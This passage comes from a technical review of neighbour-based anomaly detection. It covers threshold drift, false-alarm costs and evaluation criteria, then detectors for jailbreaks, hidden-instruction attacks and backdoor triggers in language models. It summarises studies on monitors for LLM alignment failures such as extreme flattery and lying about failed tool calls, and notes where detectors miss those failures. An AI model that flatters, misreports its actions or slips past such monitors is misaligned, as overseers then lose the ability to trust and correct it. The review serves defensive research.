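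Reference data can also become outdated. *AnoShift* (2022) documents how normal network traffic changed over ten years. Thresholds can be wrong much sooner. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used training data to set thresholds meant to flag 10% of normal inputs, but they flagged 19.4% of new normal inputs.

Letting the detector update its own reference set carries another risk. Balachandran studied detectors that store the most unusual inputs as examples of OOD data. Even if a batch contains only normal inputs, the detector stores the most unusual of them, which makes similar normal inputs look more suspicious. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "OOD" examples were normal, and the average AUROC fell by 16.3 percentage points. It fell by only 2.6 points for detectors that stored apparently normal inputs.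 An attacker can also exploit updating. NIST warns that detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent data, can learn to accept signals from corrupted sensors.

No automatic rule can fully solve this, because without labels a change in normal data can look exactly like contamination. Suppose 5% of inputs are abnormal and look just like the most unusual 10% of normal inputs. Those normal inputs are 9.5% of all inputs, so 14.5% look unusual in total. A change in the normal data could produce the same inputs with no abnormal ones among them. To keep false alarms at 10% in that case, the detector can flag at most 10% of all inputs. That is about 69% of the unusual ones, so it catches at most 69% of the abnormal inputs.

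### What false alarms cost

Suppose a service receives a million inputs and 1 in 10,000 is an attack. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of normal inputs, the rate at which MeetSafe operates. It would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise 99,990 false alarms, or about 1,100 for each attack caught. At one minute per alarm, an analyst would spend more than 18 hours checking false alarms for each attack caught.

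The next table shows what happens if the detector flags fewer normal inputs but still catches 90% of attacks. Keeping the rate at 90% is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks.

| Normal inputs flagged | False alarms per attack caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,111 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 111 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 47% |

In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting network intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that most such detectors still flagged around 1 in 100 normal events, and that rates as low as 1 in 1,000 were rare.

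A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 87.9%, using a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of cases were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% would be. The false-alarm rate also depended on the kind of normal data, since the detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of harder ones.

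*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on malicious computer commands, treats extra false alarms as preferable to missed attacks, as long as analysts are available to check them.

### What a convincing evaluation reports

Carlini and colleagues give a long checklist for testing defences, and warn that a useless defence could still pass it. Together with later guidance, it suggests that an evaluation of a detector should report at least the following:

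- What the attacker knows and how much they can change an input. The attacker should know everything except secrets that are easy to replace and hard to extract, such as fresh random numbers.
- Results against attacks designed for this particular detector, with their success rates. *Learning to Verify* (2026) adds that testers should confirm that each attack stayed within its permitted size. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's recent detector study includes tests of this kind.
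- Signs that the attacks worked properly. Larger changes should succeed more often and eventually always succeed, more search steps should no longer help, and informed attacks should beat fixed ones, a check that MeetSafe fails on two of its networks.
- The share of images on which the whole system is robust, as Tramèr defines it, so that readers can compare it with classifiers at half the distance.
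- Accuracy on normal inputs and the full trade-off between detections and false alarms. Carlini and Wagner suggest giving at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and testing on more than one dataset.
- The share of alarms that would be real at a plausible rate of attack. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends this measure, called precision, for rare threats.
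- The code and the trained model, so that other people can try to break the detector.

For a neighbour-based detector, it would also help to report the reference set's source and age, and how much the results change when the set contains a few undetected anomalies.

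## Neighbour-based detection for text and language models

Far fewer studies test neighbour-based detectors on text than on images, and the image results are a poor guide to how the detectors perform on text. An attacker can change a pixel imperceptibly, but the smallest change to a text adds, removes or replaces a character, and changing one word can reverse the meaning. A few studies apply the k-distance, LOF or LID to language-model features, but no study seems to test LRD by itself.

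### Turning a prompt into one point

Each layer of a language model produces a feature vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore produces 1,600 vectors, and a detector must select or combine some of them before it can measure a distance.

A text is usually represented by the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special marker at the start, or the vector of the last token. The start marker works in models like RoBERTa, where every token's vector can depend on the whole text. In models that generate text, such as Llama, a token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire prompt.

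Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that RoBERTa's start marker and the average over its tokens worked almost equally well for detecting OOD text. With newsgroup posts as normal text and film reviews as OOD text, the k-distance had an AUROC of 98.8% with the marker and 98.6% with the average. Averaging could matter more when only a small part of a long prompt is abnormal. If ten tokens each shift by a distance of 5 and the others don't change, the average moves by up to 2.5 in a 20-token prompt but by at most 0.05 in a 1,000-token one.

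The best layer for detection may depend on the threat. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training, disturb the early layers most. Instructions hidden in a document mainly disturbed the middle layers, and triggers planted in training disturbed middle or late layers, depending on the model. The paper's method therefore combines all layers.

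Treating each token as a separate point works badly, at least for LID. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the LID of each word in a prompt from its distances to the other words. The average was around 10 for most collections of prompts, whether harmless or adversarial. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words like "the", which reveal little about a prompt's meaning. Removing them made the estimates much less noisy but still didn't separate the two kinds of prompt.

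### Text from an unfamiliar source

Uppaal and colleagues compared the k-distance with Mahalanobis distance on features from RoBERTa's last layer before the classification head. For the k-distance, they scaled the feature vectors to length 1. The reference set was the training text for each task, such as 11,314 newsgroup posts. They tested RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95 for three of their nine pairs of datasets.

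| Normal text and OOD text | Model | k-distance | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia | Original | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| | Fine-tuned | 92.2% / 41.0% | 94.5% / 28.5% |
| Long film reviews; short film reviews | Original | 96.7% / 21.0% | 99.6% / 0.4% |
| | Fine-tuned | 86.5% / 74.1% | 89.3% / 61.8% |
| News on some topics; news on other topics | Original | 81.6% / 84.5% | 55.0% / 93.9% |
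| | Fine-tuned | 92.5% / 46.5% | 87.7% / 46.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the model detected OOD text almost perfectly when the text came from a different kind of source. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to the model placing each source in its own cluster. Fine-tuning splits the normal cluster into one cluster per class, and OOD texts land in the gaps between them. The tests may also be easy, since a newsgroup post differs from a sentence pair in length and layout as well as content.

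News on new topics was much harder to detect, and here fine-tuning helped. It was also the only case in the table where the k-distance had a clearly higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance. In the original model, the average vectors of the news topics were only about 3 degrees apart. Distance from the nearest topic's average is therefore almost the same as distance from the centre of all news, which would explain why it is a poor guide to the topic. The k-distance can still use smaller gaps between groups of articles.

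The best k was 1 throughout. On the fine-tuned newsgroup model, results stayed good until k reached the size of a class, about 400 to 600 posts. Beyond that, even a normal post's k-th neighbour had to come from another class.

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025), a benchmark covering many text datasets and language models, found that detection performance depends largely on the quality of the feature vectors. With vectors from large language models, deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance.

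### Whether a prompt is unusual and whether it is harmful

For a topic classifier, normal text is roughly the text it was trained to classify. A general-purpose assistant has no such limit on what counts as normal. Its users may reasonably ask for a sonnet, a tax calculation or a bug fix in an obscure programming language, so any reference set leaves out many harmless requests.

A distance score is likely to flag a harmless request in Swahili for help naming a goat, because it would lie far from a reference set of English office tasks. The score is also likely to accept "How can I read my wife's messages without her knowing?", a harmful request in ordinary words that probably lies close to many innocent questions about phones.

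Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts are unusual, and two of those 200 are harmful. Another 20 harmful prompts look ordinary. A detector that flagged exactly the unusual prompts would raise 198 false alarms and catch two of the 22 harmful prompts.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, treat the two questions as nearly the same. Their detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts, on the theory that harmful ones deviate from typical use. Its reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from three collections of instructions for assistants. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into a unit-length vector, and T3 calculates four neighbour features for each encoder.

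Two of the features are based on a ball around each reference prompt o, with radius r_k(o), the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour. They measure whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. A prompt at distance 0.3 from o is inside if r_k(o) is 0.4 and outside if it is 0.2, so these features adjust to local density, somewhat like LOF. The other two features are based on whether reference prompts fall inside a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. A prompt's score can therefore depend on which other prompts are tested with it. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM, fitted to safe prompts, turns the 12 numbers into one score.

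Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the SVM version had an AUROC of 99.4% and an FPR95 of 2.0%. Two baselines in the same table had FPR95s of about 52% and 53%, but Ganguly and colleagues call a trained safety classifier at 75.2% the best baseline and describe their result as 37 times better.

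The larger problem is that the harmful examples came from OffensEval and the safe ones from the instruction collections. A detector could do well on this test by distinguishing tweets from instructions, and it would then flag harmless tweets too. T3's steady results on harmful text in more than 14 languages have a similar weakness, since a detector that flagged everything unlike its English reference prompts would also produce steady results.

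T3 did much worse on some collections where harmful requests are often plainly worded. On BeaverTails, its two versions had AUROCs of 60.8% and 72.8%, compared with 85.3% for DuoGuard, a classifier trained on labelled harmful text. On XSTest, they had 58.0% and 67.9%, compared with 84.2% for DuoGuard. NNGuide, which combines neighbour similarity with classifier outputs and did well on images, was worse than guessing on four of the six toxicity collections.

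Min and colleagues' detector measures how unusually the last token's vector changes from each layer to the next, compared with 200 clean examples, and doesn't use neighbours. As a control, they gave it harmful requests without any jailbreak wording, and it flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Whether a harmful request looks unusual thus depends heavily on the model that supplies the features.

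A detector of unusual text can instead support a safety classifier. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained classifiers on about 85,000 labelled conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls, then tested them on those failures. At a threshold that flagged few normal conversations, the classifier alone caught 39% on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, raised this to 45%.

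That gain was larger than the one from a classifier 20 times the size, but the combination still missed more than half of the failures. Feng and colleagues also include 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure how often a detector flags text only because it is unfamiliar. They suggest adding such false alarms to the training data, which should help with kinds of harmless text that recur.

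### Altered prompts and jailbreaks

Yung and colleagues provide the most direct test of LID on adversarial prompts. They trained a small network to tell which of four harmless collections a prompt came from, and used its second-to-last layer to turn each whole prompt into one vector. They then estimated the LID of that vector from the distances to its k nearest neighbours. If μ is the average of these distances and r_k the largest, the standard estimate of this kind is

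LID = μ / (r_k − μ).

This works because, if the number of neighbours grows as the m-th power of the distance, the average distance is m/(m + 1) times r_k, and the formula then gives m. For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, it gives 1.4, close to the 1.44 from the maximum-likelihood formula. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of k, which doesn't affect the ranking when k is fixed.)

LID averaged 3.5 for harmless prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts included role-play jailbreaks, altered mathematics problems, and requests followed by near-gibberish that a search procedure had selected to defeat safety training.

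The full detector adds two measures of how sharply the meaning shifts from word to word. With a classifier trained on labelled attacks, it correctly classified 99.2% of 2,519 prompts, about half of them adversarial. When Yung and colleagues replaced this classifier with LOF or an isolation forest, neither of which needs examples of attacks, accuracy fell to about 90%. Training on labelled attacks therefore removed most of the errors, at least for the kinds of attack in the training data.

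Like T3's, these figures may be optimistic because the harmless and adversarial prompts came from different collections. The network had also learned to recognise the harmless collections, so a harmless prompt from elsewhere might have a high LID too.

Another approach measures the intrinsic dimension of the point cloud formed by a prompt's tokens. Yung and colleagues found that this dimension mostly tracked the prompt's length, with a correlation of 0.92, and didn't separate harmless from adversarial prompts. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) had more success separating malicious from harmless prompts with a linear classifier trained on the dimension at every layer. The dimension also rose when they shuffled a prompt's tokens and was strongly correlated with how unpredictable the text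 was, so by itself it seems to measure unusualness more than harm.

Labels also helped in Min and colleagues' comparison. Their detector, which learns only from clean examples, flagged 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks and 62% to 100% of two other kinds. LLMScan, a classifier trained on labelled attacks, had an AUROC of 99% to 100% in three of four tests. The average gap between the two detectors was 16 percentage points on Llama-3-8B but only 3 on Qwen2.5-14B. LLMScan took at least 65 times as much computation per prompt.

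Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also train on labelled jailbreaks, with a separate classifier for each layer. They use the results to skip the layers that respond most strongly to a jailbreak. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, skipping these layers blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts.

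### Triggers planted in training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that only a certain trigger in the input activates. The best evidence on LOF comes from a related problem. EleutherAI trained language models to answer questions accurately when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". A detector that had seen only normal behaviour then had to recognise the other kind. A simple method had an average AUROC of 95%.

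But the detector may have been detecting the name "Alice" instead of a change in how the model answered. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names of each type in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The reference set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, and the test used hard questions with 12 other names of each type. This made detection harder on most tasks.

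They compared LOF with Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using three kinds of features. The first was the ordinary feature vectors at various layers. The second was the estimated effect on the model's answer of altering each of its attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens. The third was the estimated effect of similar changes on a simple classifier that predicts the model's answers. These are the average AUROCs:

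| Features | Mistral, LOF | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Llama, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors | 84.6% | 81.6% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| Effects on the answer | 85.0% | 82.7% | 73.0% | 63.9% |
| Effects on the classifier | 85.2% | 84.6% | 73.7% | 65.2% |

LOF was ahead in all six comparisons, though often only slightly. The two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 on the feature vectors. Johnston and colleagues didn't test the k-distance, so LOF's lead could come simply from using neighbours rather than from comparing densities.

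Detection performance depended much more on the task than on the score used. On arithmetic, the average AUROC over all detectors was between 86% and 97% for both models. On questions about city populations, it was 91% for Mistral but 49% for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two types of name.

Much of this variation depended on how far apart the two behaviours lay inside the model. For a given layer, Johnston and colleagues measured

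S = (distance between the Alice and Bob averages)² / total variance of the feature vectors.

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator can't calculate S in advance, because doing so requires examples of the hidden behaviour.

In a research update, EleutherAI called the Llama results "discouraging", because a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would miss. The group decided to give the work lower priority.

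Min and colleagues report stronger results on deliberately planted backdoors, again with a detector that does not use neighbours. It reduced the average success rate of the attacks to 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3-8B, the rate was 9.4%, or 4.2% excluding a model that misbehaved even without its trigger. The detector also flagged 12% to 16% of clean inputs. Nobody seems to have run the k-distance or LOF on the same backdoors, so it is unclear whether neighbour scores would do better.
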